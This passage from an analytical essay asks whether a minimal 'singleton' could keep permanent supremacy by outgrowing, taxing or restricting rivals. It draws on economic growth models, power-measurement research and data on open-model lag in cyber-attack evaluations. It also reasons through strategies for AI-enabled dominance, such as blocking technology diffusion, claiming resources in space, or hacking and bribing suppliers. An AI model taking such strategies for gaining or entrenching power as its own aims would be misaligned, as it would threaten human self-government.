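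Suppose a deal would raise the leader's strength from 100 to 130 and the rival's from 50 to 70. In the ratio form with m = 1, the leader's chance of winning a later war falls from 0.67 to 0.65. In the difference form with k = 0.02, it rises from 0.73 to 0.77. The leader might therefore refuse the deal if it relied on the ratio form, but would sign it if it relied on the difference form.

Even the first leader might sign a deal if it cared about wealth. If the winner of a war took everything, a leader in the ratio form with m = 1 would expect to get S/(S + R) of the total S + R, which is the S it already has. It would therefore gain from any deal that made it richer, however much the rival gained. Only a leader that valued supremacy for its own sake, or needed it, would reject such deals.

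The blog post *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) distinguishes between the division of a good, in which one side's larger share is always the other's smaller one, and any benefits that follow from the agreement. In 1993, for instance, China and India reaffirmed their existing border, which left India with less than it wanted, regardless of any goodwill that followed. A singleton's supremacy is like the border, since no agreement could give everybody more of it. Wealth is more like the benefits that follow, and a singleton can share in it freely as long as doing so doesn't reopen the question of who is in charge.

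A singleton may find it hard to let a region become powerful without also giving it a larger say. Powell (1996) found that the probability of war depends on the disparity between the existing division of benefits and the distribution of power. When the disparity is small, neither side can gain enough by force to outweigh its losses from fighting. If the region became more powerful but never got a larger say, the disparity would grow. The singleton could narrow it by making concessions, but large enough concessions would end its supremacy.

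Worries about relative gains also have less effect when there are more competitors. If there are only two states, each can limit the other's relative gain by refusing to deal, but a state that refuses when there are twenty loses the benefit while the other nineteen go on trading. A singleton surrounded by many smaller powers could achieve little by withholding its own trade. To slow them down, it would have to restrict their dealings with each other, which is much more intrusive.

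### Rulers who block new technology

A government may also hold back its own economy. In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) ask why some governments obstruct technology that would make their countries richer. A ruler who was sure of staying in power would welcome it, because he could tax the proceeds. But new technology can enrich competing groups or disturb the arrangements that keep him in power, so a ruler who fears being replaced may block it. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the political replacement effect.

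In their model, a new technology multiplies output and the ruler's tax revenue by α. Citizens then decide whether to replace the ruler, at a cost that partly depends on luck. The ruler's advantage over challengers is μ if he adopts the technology and γμ if he blocks it, where γ > 1 because change weakens his position. He keeps power with probability ½ + μ if he adopts it and ½ + γμ − (α − 1) if he blocks it, with both probabilities limited to between 0 and 1. The α − 1 is subtracted because citizens are more willing to remove a ruler who denies them growth. He adopts the technology when α times his probability of keeping power under adoption is at least as large as his probability of keeping power under blocking.

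Take α = 1.1 and γ = 3. These values are only illustrative, but they show how the ruler's choice depends on his security:

- With μ = 0, he has a 50% chance of keeping power if he adopts the technology and 40% if he blocks it, so he adopts it.
- With μ = 0.2, he has a 70% chance if he adopts it and is certain to survive if he blocks it. The extra revenue doesn't make up for the risk, so he blocks it.
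- With μ = 0.5, he is safe either way and adopts it.

Rulers therefore allow growth when they face strong competition or are very secure, and obstruct it when they are in between. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to interpret the uneven spread of industry in nineteenth-century Europe. On an index of industrial output per person that sets Britain in 1900 at 100, Germany rose from 15 in 1860 to 85 in 1913, while Russia rose only from 8 to 20. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that landed elites in Britain, and later in Germany, felt secure enough to accept factories and railways, whereas those in Russia and Austria-Hungary did not. They call such interpretations necessarily speculative, and comparing a few countries that differed in many other ways can't establish the theory.

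A singleton faces little competition, so it could resemble either the secure ruler or the nervous one. Bostrom defines a singleton as able to prevent any threat to its supremacy, which would make it the secure one. It would then have no reason to block growth and could tax it instead. On this view, a singleton that caps its subjects' wealth isn't fully secure.

Acemoglu and Robinson's ruler will risk losing power for money, which weakens the reassurance. With μ = 0.45 in the same example, he would certainly keep power if he blocked the technology, but he adopts it and accepts a 5% chance of losing power. If he faces that choice every period, he has only an even chance of lasting about fourteen periods. A singleton that put permanence first would block the technology in this case. It would allow growth only if its security were complete and growth did not reduce it. The model does not account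 for such a reduction, because it treats μ as fixed.

Acemoglu and Robinson credit Britain's aristocracy with a strategy of gradual concessions that preserved its power for at least a century after industrialisation began to affect politics. That was a considerable achievement for a ruling class, but it would count as a slow failure for an agency that must never lose its supremacy.

Two other results bear on a minimal singleton. The first is that rulers are more likely to block change when they have large rents to lose, meaning income or privileges that come with holding power. A minimal singleton that took little for itself would have less to protect. The second is that rulers are less likely to block change when they face a strong foreign enemy, since a backward country is easier to invade. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that Russia's defeat in the Crimean War and American pressure on Japan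 changed elites' attitudes to industry in this way. A singleton with no rivals outside its domain would lack this reason to accept the risks of growth inside it.

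## Growth models: outgrowing rivals instead of holding them down

A leader that always grew faster than everyone else would never have to choose between fighting a rising rival and making concessions to it. It could leave other economies alone and still pull further ahead.

Governments already find the strategy of outgrowing rivals attractive. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), the US president's Council of Economic Advisers compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising nations pulled ahead after centuries in which most economies had grown at similarly slow rates. The Council presents innovation, infrastructure and deregulation as the groundwork for American dominance in AI. These policies are meant to speed up the leader, and none requires slowing anyone else down.

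### Growth that speeds up with size

Tom Davidson, who studies the economics of advanced AI, asks in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) whether the country that leads in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage through its economy alone, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. He describes the essay as speculative.

Ordinary growth wouldn't be enough to outgrow rivals, since economies that grow exponentially at the same rate keep the same shares of the total. But Davidson thinks growth could change after artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI and robots that can do people's mental and physical work. A country could then use its output to build more AI and robot workers, which would produce more output to build still more. Its growth rate would keep rising as its economy got bigger.

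He represents this with the equation Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is an economy's starting size, t is time in years and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is kY, so an economy that is twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose two economies start at 60 and 40, with k = 0.001:

| Year | Leader | Follower | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
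| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |

The leader's growth rate rises from 6% to 60% a year over this period, and the follower's from 4% to 10%. The follower reaches 60, the leader's starting size, after about eight years and four months, and its lag in time stays constant from then on. The gap in size widens because the leader grows by more and more in that amount of time. Forethought gives a similar example, in which an economy with a 50% lead and today's 3% growth is about 14 years ahead. Once output doubles every two years, that 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, so the leader is 128 times as large.

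The follower in the table still becomes two and a half times as rich, with no cap on its wealth, computing power or technology. A minimal singleton that could keep its lead this way would have little reason to interfere.

The equation can't hold for long, since it makes the leader's output infinite before year 17. Growth may also not accelerate at all. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021), a report published by Open Philanthropy, examined how likely it was that world output would grow by more than 30% a year at some time before 2100, and concluded that such growth was "plausible but far from certain". World growth has sped up greatly over the last 10,000 years, but income per person in the most advanced economies has grown at a steady rate for the last 150. Growth of 30% a year would be unprecedented, research may bring diminishing returns, and a few tasks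 that machines can't do might hold back the rest of the economy. If growth stays exponential, a larger economy doesn't grow faster because of its size, and the leader has to find some other way to stay ahead.

### Trade and self-sufficiency

Because countries trade, their growth depends on the size of their trading bloc, with larger blocs growing faster. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. Suppose it stopped trading and the rest of the world formed a single bloc. With k = 0.001 and current world output set at 100, American output would grow from 25 to about 33 in ten years, while the bloc's would grow from 75 to 300. The American share would fall to 10%. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else.

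A bloc with a bare majority would increase its share only slowly. In the same example, a bloc that started with 51% of output would have 54% after fifteen years, compared with 86% for the bloc that started with 60%. The 51% bloc's lead would be less than ten months.

Davidson thinks a country that led in AI might well come to produce more than half of world output. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio between them would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States about 73% of the total. China, starting from a fifth of world output, would reach two thirds. This extrapolates from one case, and Britain's share could rise eightfold only because it started below an eighth. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output, so they wouldn't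 need to repeat Britain's rise.

A majority bloc would still depend on outsiders. No country can make advanced chips alone without a large loss of productivity, and if the United States cut itself off, it would have to rediscover what ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, already knows. Davidson imagines a sudden break that reduces everyone's output to a third. The leader would keep its majority and still outgrow the rest. He thinks a leader might accept the loss if output were doubling every year or even every week, since it would soon recover. The leader might also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw in order to negotiate terms that preserved its lead.

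How far a loss sets the leader back depends heavily on when it happens. In the example with 60 and 40, a fall from 60 to 20 in the first year would set the leader back by 33 years, while a fall from 600 to 200 in year 15 would set it back by three years and four months. The result also depends on the assumption of equal losses. If the leader fell from 60 to 20 while everyone else fell only from 40 to 25, the leader would lose its majority, and the same equation would then favor the others.

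### Blocking diffusion

Followers can copy the leader, and Davidson finds this objection the most convincing. They can buy the leader's robots and take them apart, steal its secrets or train their own AI on its AI's outputs. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for parts of the twentieth century by adopting existing technologies, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods.

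AGI might even increase diffusion. An American company with abundant artificial labour would earn the most by combining it with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States. For example, its AI might teach workers in a German factory to build better robots. Those robots, and the next generation they helped build, would be in Germany. If several American companies competed to sell such services, German firms might capture most of the profit.

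Davidson tentatively concludes that a leader could outgrow the world, but only if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. It would have to forbid sales that would enrich both its own companies and their customers. Each of these sales teaches the buyer's country something about how to make the product, and the seller has no reason to charge for that. By blocking them, the leader would give up some wealth now for a larger share of the world's wealth later. Davidson doubts that the United States, with its competing firms and liberal values, would do this to other democracies. He thinks it more likely that the United States and its allies would extend their export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian states, or that a small group would seize power and deliberately pursue dominance.

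Outgrowing rivals therefore still involves holding them back, by blocking the diffusion of technology to them. This is milder than a growth cap, because followers remain free to invent and to get as rich as their own inventions allow. But it is much broader than a capability threshold such as a ban on building superintelligence, which restricts one technology. A leader trying to preserve an economic lead would have to guard every technology that contributes much to growth, including better robots, batteries and drugs.

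In a LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, objected that technology would diffuse too slowly to matter. If China's economy were advancing at a hundred times the normal speed, foreign engineers who bought a Chinese product would need months or years to work out how to make it, and by then it would be obsolete. Spying would also become harder once AI systems had replaced the researchers a foreign agency might recruit.

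Davidson replied that the followers would have AI too, and that copying a finished product should speed up at least as much as inventing it. Kokotajlo had imagined a leader with superintelligence and followers without it. In *AI 2027*, when the leader's research runs at a hundred times normal speed, a project six months behind doesn't yet have AI as good as the best human researchers. Davidson accepted that copying could well be too slow in that case, but he expected followers to get AI as good as the leader's once the burst of software progress ended, possibly with years of industrial growth still to come.

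By the end, Davidson and Kokotajlo disagreed mainly about how fast a leader could build up physical capital. Davidson granted that a leader could outgrow everyone else if it acquired more than half of the world's useful physical capital within about six months of the end of the software burst, but he was less confident than Kokotajlo that machines would multiply that fast. He also pointed out that suppliers such as ASML could hold out for a large share of the profits, and that governments could tax whatever foreign companies produced on their soil. Kokotajlo thought a superintelligent company could get around an obstinate supplier by hacking it, buying it or bribing its staff.

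Kokotajlo was the more confident of the two that a lead would grow by itself. Yet on his account, faster growth alone would not make the leader permanently dominant. He too wrote that the leader must at some point use its economic advantage to conquer territory, or else claim resources in space, because the rest of the world would otherwise catch up.

### Splinter groups and the end of growth

A bloc that outgrows everyone else sets a precedent that its own members might fear. Davidson imagines a hundred people with equal shares of the economy. Fifty-one of them form a trading bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Anyone who foresaw this might prefer a rule against outgrowing others.

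He thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country would face even less risk, since its government could stop part of the economy from breaking away. The second answer is awkward for a singleton, because even a government that had outgrown all outsiders would have to supervise trade among its own people, in case a majority of them began trading only with each other.

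A single company might also try to outgrow everyone else. In Davidson's example, a company with a monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of machines that can build copies of themselves, while the rest of the world owns about $400 trillion of productive capital. If the machines double in number every month, the company has $512 trillion after nine months. Davidson thought this unlikely because he expected physical capital to take about a year to double soon after AGI, though he later found faster doubling more plausible. At one doubling a year, the company would need almost nine years to overtake the rest of the world, even if nobody else grew. That would give a singleton plenty of warning, but with monthly doubling it would have to recognise the company as a threat when it owned only 0.25% of the world's capital.

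Accelerating growth must also end once technology approaches its limits. The leader then has little left to discover, and followers keep copying until they catch up. Suppose a country produces 90% of world output because it has better technology, but controls only 25% of the land, energy and minerals. Once everyone has the same technology, its share of output might fall back towards 25%. Davidson notes that it could prevent this by taking control of unclaimed resources, above all in space, while it was still ahead. A 90% share of resources wouldn't shrink when others caught up in technology.

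Fixing resource shares would make an economic lead permanent, but only by capping everyone else's share at the remaining tenth. They could use that tenth however they liked, and a tenth of the solar system's energy would make them enormously rich by present standards.

### Decisive economic advantage

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a RAND report, gives a fuller model of when a lead grows or shrinks. A decisive economic advantage is a state of competition in which an early lead reinforces itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance. Unlike Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, it does not imply that the leader could dominate the world by force.

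The model has two blocs and follows three gaps between them. The technology gap x measures how much better the leader's AI is, the deployment gap z measures how much more widely the leader uses AI, and the hardware gap h measures its lead in the chips and data centres needed to run it. All three are logarithms of ratios, so a gap of zero means equality. The leader begins with a head start that lasts between three months and two years and then fades. After that, if hardware is plentiful, the first two gaps follow

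dx/dt = ax + βz

dz/dt = ρx + bz.

The coefficient a describes how the technology gap affects its own growth. It is negative if followers catch up by copying and positive if better AI helps the leader build still better AI. A value of −0.14 would halve the gap in about five years. The coefficient b describes the same effect for deployment and is always negative in the simulations. β measures how much the leader learns from using AI widely, and ρ measures how much better AI encourages wider use.

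If a is positive, the gaps always widen. If a is negative, they can still widen when βρ > ab. A technology gap of x tends to support a deployment gap of ρx/|b|, which adds βρx/|b| to the technology gap each year, while copying removes |a|x. The lead grows when the addition exceeds the loss. With a = b = −0.2, for example, ab is 0.04, so the lead grows if β and ρ each exceed 0.2. If the leader blocked enough diffusion to change a to −0.1, the threshold for βρ would fall to 0.02.

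Hardware can limit this process, because a bloc can't deploy more AI than it has machines to run. But the leader can also invest its extra income in hardware. If μ is the strength of that reinvestment and c is the rate at which the hardware gap changes by itself, then with freely adjusting capital the lead grows when βμ > a(c + μ). Suppose β = 0.2 and a = c = −0.15. With μ = 0.05, the left side is 0.010 and the right side is 0.015, so the follower catches up. With μ = 0.1, which Sytsma compares to a wartime level of investment, the left side is 0.020 and the right side is 0.0075, so the lead grows. A leader in this position could stay ahead just by building more data centres.

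Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen coefficients. The two blocs converged in about 20 to 24% of them, depending on the length of the head start and how fast capital adjusted. The share in which the leader's income was at least a hundred times the follower's within twenty years ranged from 39%, with a three-month head start and slow-adjusting capital, to 62%, with a two-year head start and fast-adjusting capital. In the remaining runs the gap also widened, often very slowly, and the leader was on average only about 30% richer after twenty years.

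Self-reinforcing AI progress (a positive *a*) was present in 96% of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, partly because of the ranges Sytsma assumed. He drew *a* from a uniform distribution between −0.30 and 0.50, so about five eighths of the draws were positive, and each of those had to diverge. This implies that about four in five runs with self-reinforcing progress reached a hundredfold gap. Among runs without it, only about one in twenty did, and more than half converged. So if self-reinforcing progress is unlikely, most leads should stay modest or disappear.

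The other ranges are also wide. Sytsma let β and ρ vary from 0 to 1 because there has been nothing comparable to AGI to estimate them from. His upper limit for the parameter *a* depends on a guess that a quarter of the leader's extra software progress would never reach the follower. The percentages show how the model behaves across these assumptions, and he warns against reading them as forecasts.

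He also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. A policy of denial hampers the leader's research and its access to chips, while containment restricts its markets in other countries. The table gives the share of hundredfold gaps that each policy prevented within the twenty years:

| Follower's policy | With self-reinforcing progress | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
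| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Medium containment | 0.6% | 15% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19% |

These tests model a weaker side trying to slow a stronger one. A singleton would be the stronger side, so the results are direct evidence of how well rivals could slow it, but only indirect evidence of how well it could hold them down. The right-hand column also comes from only about 80 runs.

The tests suggest that if another bloc overtook the singleton in self-reinforcing AI, the singleton would become the follower, and even strong denial would usually come too late. Denial worked better when the follower acted at the first signs of a lead, preventing about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps in the self-reinforcing case. The singleton would have more time to respond to a rival that was only getting richer through investment. This favours a narrow restriction on self-improving AI over a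 general cap on wealth, provided the singleton can tell which process is under way.

Sytsma leaves out alliances and the use of force. These omissions are serious for a singleton, because its followers might combine or attack before the gap grew too large to overcome. He also says that a decisive economic advantage need not be permanent. If followers found copying easier the further behind they were, the gap in his model would stop growing at some large but finite size. That might be enough for a singleton, which needs only a safe lead.

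### Keeping pace through taxation

The leader in these models is a whole economy, whereas a minimal singleton would own only a small part of one. But it could raise money from the rest of the economy and spend it on staying ahead in the few fields that matter to its security. The following arithmetic is illustrative and doesn't come from a published model.

Suppose the singleton collects 5% of world output in tax and spends it all on security. A rival produces 20% of world output and spends a tenth of that, or 2% of world output, on arms. The singleton outspends it by 2.5 to 1. If every part of the world economy grows at the same rate, whether 3% or 30% a year, that ratio stays the same, so the singleton doesn't need to restrain growth as such.

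But a rival that produced 60% of world output and spent a tenth of that on arms would be spending 6% of world output, more than the singleton. Their military spending is equal when the rival's share of output reaches 50%. A rival that grew 3 percentage points a year faster than everyone else would go from 20% to 50% in about 46 years. The singleton would therefore have to limit how concentrated the world's wealth became, perhaps by breaking up any company or federation that got too large. Limiting anyone's share of the world's wealth still caps growth, but it is the mildest kind of cap, because everyone can get richer without limit as long as nobody gets too far ahead.

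How low the ceiling must be depends on several things:

- **Mobilisation.** A rival that could put 30% of its output into arms would match the singleton with only a sixth of world output. Limits on private armies would help here more than limits on wealth.
- **Refusal to pay.** If the rival withholds its taxes, the singleton collects only from everyone else, and the rival draws level at a third of world output.
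- **The margin needed for safety.** In the ratio form of Hirshleifer's contest function, a lead of 2.5 to 1 gives a 71% chance of winning with m = 1 and 94% with m = 3. For a 99% chance, the rival's share would have to stay below about 11% with m = 3, and below about half of one per cent with m = 1.

The last of these is the most troubling. If superior strength is only weakly decisive, a 5% tax would protect the singleton only in a world of very small companies and states, and keeping them small would take constant interference. The singleton could raise the tax instead, but a tax of a third of everyone's income would be hard to call minimal.

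An existing arsenal would help only a little if growth were fast. When military spending grows at a continuous rate of 30% a year, about 60% of all the money ever spent on arms was spent in the last three years. A singleton with a large stock of old weapons would therefore still have to buy new ones at nearly the same pace as its rivals.

Accelerating growth would also make concentration harder to prevent. In Davidson's model, a self-contained bloc gains share if it has more than half of world output and loses share if it has less. A singleton would have to keep every possible rival bloc below half, because limiting the share of a bloc above half would soon require limiting its growth. Open trade between regions would help, since regions that trade freely with one another grow together.

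A singleton that relied on taxes would also have less reason to stop its technology from spreading. A leader trying to outgrow the world loses its advantage when others copy its technology, whereas a singleton that taxes the world gains revenue when poor regions catch up. The spread of technology also makes it less likely that any one region will pull far ahead. The singleton would still have to keep the most dangerous weapons to itself, because outspending a rival offers little protection once the rival can afford a weapon that works however much weaker the rival is.

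## How readily wealth becomes military and AI capability

Comparing a singleton's arms spending with a rival's assumes that both get about the same strength for their money. The argument for growth caps also assumes that owners of wealth can easily turn it into military or AI capability.

### Predicting who wins disputes

The political scientist Michael Beckley compared ways of measuring national strength in *The Power of Nations* (2018). Most scholars use gross measures such as total output (GDP). Beckley thinks these exaggerate the strength of large, poor countries, which have to spend most of their output on their people's basic welfare and security (Reardon 2019, *H-Diplo/ISSF Article Review 122*). Nobody has the data to subtract those costs directly for enough countries and years, so he multiplies GDP by GDP per person as a rough substitute.

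Beckley measures a country's strength by multiplying its GDP by its GDP per person. Suppose two countries each produce $10 trillion, one with 100 million people and the other with a billion. The first is ten times as strong by this measure, although a cap on total output would treat them alike. A country with a constant population becomes four times as strong when its output doubles. If Beckley is right, a leader that tracks only a rival's GDP will underestimate the threat to its margin when the rival's people are getting richer.

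Reardon finds Beckley's historical cases the most revealing part of the evidence. By total output, nineteenth-century China looks like a superpower and outranks Britain, which defeated it in both Opium Wars. By Beckley's measure, Britain was three times as strong as China in 1870.

Beckley also tested the measures on a large set of militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. The side that was stronger by his measure won 70% of them. The side with the larger total output won 64%, as did the side with the higher score on the Composite Index of National Capability, which combines population, military spending and other indicators. Reardon calls the improvement important but modest. He suspects it comes mainly from disputes involving large, relatively poor states such as China and Russia, and that gross measures may work well enough elsewhere.

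Wealth predicts who wins these disputes better than chance, but the poorer side still wins often. The figures may understate how much wealth matters, because states that expect to lose can give way before a dispute begins, and those cases never enter the data. However, most of these disputes were over something much smaller than supremacy, so winning one is weak evidence that a state could overthrow a singleton.

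Income per person may also matter for a reason other than Beckley's, or lower income may be a military advantage. A post on Duck of Minerva, a blog about world politics, objects to Beckley's reasoning on the grounds that low incomes can make forces cheaper to develop, build and field. A poor rival might then get more soldiers and ships per dollar than a rich singleton.

Another of Reardon's criticisms, which bears more directly on growth caps, is that Beckley mostly compares rivals' strengths at the time of a dispute and says less about why they change over the years. The exception is the Soviet Union, which spent 2 to 3% of its GDP on military research yet was a generation or more behind the United States in fifteen of the twenty most important military technologies. Its total output made it look increasingly powerful while Beckley's measure showed it in long-term decline, so a singleton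 that watched only output would have misjudged the threat.

Kitchen (2026), in *Methods of National Power Analysis*, doubts that any single measure of national power makes sense. He argues that most resources convert poorly into one another and that their usefulness depends on what a state is trying to do, and to whom. Military spending is a poor guide even to military strength, because corruption and veterans' pensions raise it without adding capability, and because one year's budget leaves out weapons bought earlier. GDP can change greatly with the way it is measured. Nigeria's rose by 89% in 2014 when the country revised its statistical methods. If a singleton capped output as measured by GDP, states would have a strong incentive to use methods that kept the figure low.

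Kitchen's case is mostly conceptual, and it seems to conflict with the finding that GDP alone predicts the winner in 64% of disputes. Both can be right if wealth helps on average but is a poor guide to whether a particular state can do a particular thing. A singleton deciding whom to restrain needs to know what each state can do. Kitchen recommends assessing power separately in each area of competition, using a theory of how the resources in that area produce an effect.

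### Why advanced weapons are hard to copy

Scholars have generally assumed that rising states enjoy an "advantage of backwardness", since they can use the leader's research without paying for it. Gilli and Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that weapons have become so complex that imitation no longer saves much time or money. Imperial Germany was able to build a battleship comparable to Britain's new Dreadnought before the First World War, but a century later China was struggling to build jet fighters as good as America's.

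One obstacle to turning wealth into military capability is the precision that advanced weapons require. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), the Gillis point out that even a 0.1% probability of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter such as the F-35. If that were the risk on each flight, an aircraft would have a 63% chance of at least one failure in 1,000 flights. They say China lags in engines, aerospace software and stealth.

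Another obstacle is tacit knowledge, the know-how engineers acquire through practice and can't fully explain in a manual. In War on the Rocks, a defence publication, the Gillis quote former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen." A rich state can hire engineers and build laboratories, but it may still have to repeat much of the leader's trial and error.

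Some of the difficulty of imitation is deliberate, however. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) criticises the Gillis for giving too little attention to the arms trade, and points to export controls and intellectual property law as government-made barriers. Anti-proliferation treaties exist because the technical barriers to some weapons are too low to stop their spread. If imitation is slow partly because of such rules, a singleton that abolished them should expect its technological lead to be shorter.

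Foreign technology can also speed up imitation. *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, testimony from a 2014 hearing of the USCC, a US congressional commission on China, credits China's improved weapons to better manufacturing combined with foreign components and technology obtained through trade and espionage. China has also made progress since the Gillis wrote, and in 2021 it displayed a J-20 stealth fighter with Chinese-made engines. Complexity seems to have delayed a rich and determined imitator by decades, which is useful to a leader, but a singleton needs a permanent lead.

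Even a state that can build or buy a weapon may be unable to use it well. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money it costs and how much an armed force has to reorganise to use it. Aircraft carriers are expensive and require a lot of reorganisation, because a navy has to learn to fight with ships and planes together. Nuclear weapons cost a great deal but require less reorganisation. Suicide bombing is cheap, but an established armed group may have to change its methods and beliefs to adopt it.

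A wealth cap acts only on the first requirement. It would do the most to keep others from getting aircraft carriers, which already spread slowly, and almost nothing to stop the spread of cheap methods that a new group can adopt from the start.

### A poor state with nuclear weapons

North Korea has nuclear weapons and South Korea has none, although South Korea's central bank estimates that the North's economy is about one sixtieth the size of the South's. The North has roughly half as many people, so it is about 1,800 times weaker on Beckley's measure, which multiplies GDP by GDP per capita. It tested its first nuclear device in 2006, about a decade after a famine that killed hundreds of thousands of its people.

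Average income is a poor guide to a country's military capability because a government can concentrate its spending. Reardon notes that states like North Korea may be more willing to impose hardship on their people to pay for the military, though he thinks doing this too much would endanger stability at home. North Korea still built nuclear weapons within those limits. It also got help enriching uranium from the network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, so it didn't have to develop everything itself.

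If a singleton had tried to stop North Korea from building a nuclear bomb by imposing the same ceiling on every country's output, the ceiling would have had to be lower than North Korea's own output. That would have shrunk South Korea's economy by more than 98%, even though South Korea didn't pose the danger. A higher ceiling would have restrained only richer countries and left North Korea able to continue building the bomb.

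This single case concerns a fixed-level threat, so it is not evidence that a poor state could win a long contest of industrial production. A cap on wealth would be more effective in that kind of contest.

### What money buys in AI

An AI developer needs chips, electricity, skilled staff and data, and money buys all of these to some extent. A rich newcomer can order chips if chipmakers will sell to it, and it can pay for power, although new power stations and grid connections take years to build. It can hire experienced researchers and license data, but it will find it harder to buy a team that already works well together and has learned from its own failed training runs.

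But followers can avoid some of these costs. Epoch AI's research collection *Open-weight models* describes DeepSeek's R1 as rivalling OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. The parameters of an open-weight model are public, so other people can download, run and modify it without having trained it themselves. A finished model is also a file that a thief can copy whole, so Carter's remark about theft applies better to fighter engines than to AI models.

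Researchers usually measure how far open models trail by finding the earliest closed model with an equal score and counting the months between the two releases. In the table, the July figure comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the rest from Epoch AI:

| Capability | Published | Lag of leading open models |
|---|---|---|
| Overall index | October 2025 | 3 months |
| Overall index | May 2026 | 4 months |
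| Cyber tasks | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Cyber index | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

Open and closed models differed by an average of 7 points on the overall index in Epoch AI's October 2025 analysis and 8 points in its May 2026 analysis, so the gap barely changed.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested models on 70 short tasks of particular hacking skills, with five attempts at each. It also tested them on simulated networks, where a model had to carry out a whole attack by itself. One simulation had 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On the long attack it got as far as a model released nearly seven months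 earlier.

Tests of open models in 2025 had found a lag of 6 to 10 months, so AISI concludes that the gap has narrowed. Epoch AI's October figure is at the upper end of AISI's range, but it comes from different tests and a newer model, GLM-5.3, so it doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

AISI warns against inferring anything about capabilities other than cyber. It also declines to predict whether open models will match the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. The simulated networks had no active defenders, which makes them easier than well-protected real ones. However, the researchers may have slightly underestimated the open models because they didn't try to maximize the models' performance.

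A short lag can also hide a large difference in capability. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, calculates that GLM-5.2 matched the overall score of a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. GLM-5.2 scored 51, but the best closed model had already reached 60. The 3.4-month lag measures how recently a closed model had reached 51, not how long an open model will take to reach 60. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, similarly found that GLM-5.2 probably had the best cyber capabilities of any open model at its release but was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

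The measured gap also depends on which tests are used. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models*, compares public benchmarks with private ones and suggests that the public ones underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that correction applied to Epoch AI's estimate of four months, the true gap would be closer to eight. The post notes that its data are imperfect and that outside companies hosting open models may run them badly, which would make the gap look larger than it is.

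These measurements compare closed models with open ones, not rich developers with poor ones, and training a leading open model still takes a lot of money. The effect on poor users is easier to see. A long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with the closed models it used for comparison, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which performed worse. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. No plausible cap on wealth would prevent people from spending these amounts.

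### Watching the conversion instead of the wealth

Beckley's data show how often the richer side gets its way, but they don't measure how quickly money becomes weapons. The history of jet fighters is better evidence of that speed when a large state is building something very complex. The AI figures measure how soon a capability one developer has reached becomes available to others, including people who could never have paid to develop it. Whether a singleton could safely wait and watch depends on these speeds.

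A singleton could probably spot a rival turning wealth into complex weapons early enough to stop it. The rival has to build factories, test engines and train crews over many years, and most of that is hard to hide. North Korea's nuclear programme was also slow. The reactor that produced its first plutonium started running in 1986, twenty years before the first test. Other governments knew about the reactor long before the bomb, but they didn't stop the programme. A singleton would have had plenty of warning too, but the warning would have helped only if it was able and willing to act.

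In AI, the best opportunity to intervene comes before a model spreads. Training a leading model takes a large data centre, which inspectors could in principle find, although the compute needed for any given capability keeps falling. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies, and a user can remove the safeguards and run the model on a private machine. A singleton could then no longer watch for a slow conversion of wealth into capability. AISI treats the months between a closed model and its open equivalent as time for defenders to prepare, and a singleton with access to the best closed models could do the same. To keep a dangerous capability from spreading at all, it would have to control the release of weights and protect them from theft, however rich or poor the people who wanted them were.

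Money would still affect how many attacks a rival could run. At $46 a run, $1 million would pay for more than 20,000 runs of the attack that AISI simulated, and $1 billion would pay for a thousand times as many. But that many runs would also need a great deal of computing power, so a singleton could look for large, unexplained users of chips and leave the rest of the rival's wealth uncapped.

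## The record of power transitions and hegemony

Leading states have often had to decide how to respond to a faster-growing rival. Political scientists have mostly studied whether these episodes end in war. A singleton would care more about whether the leader stayed on top, and the two questions can have different answers.

### Power transition theory

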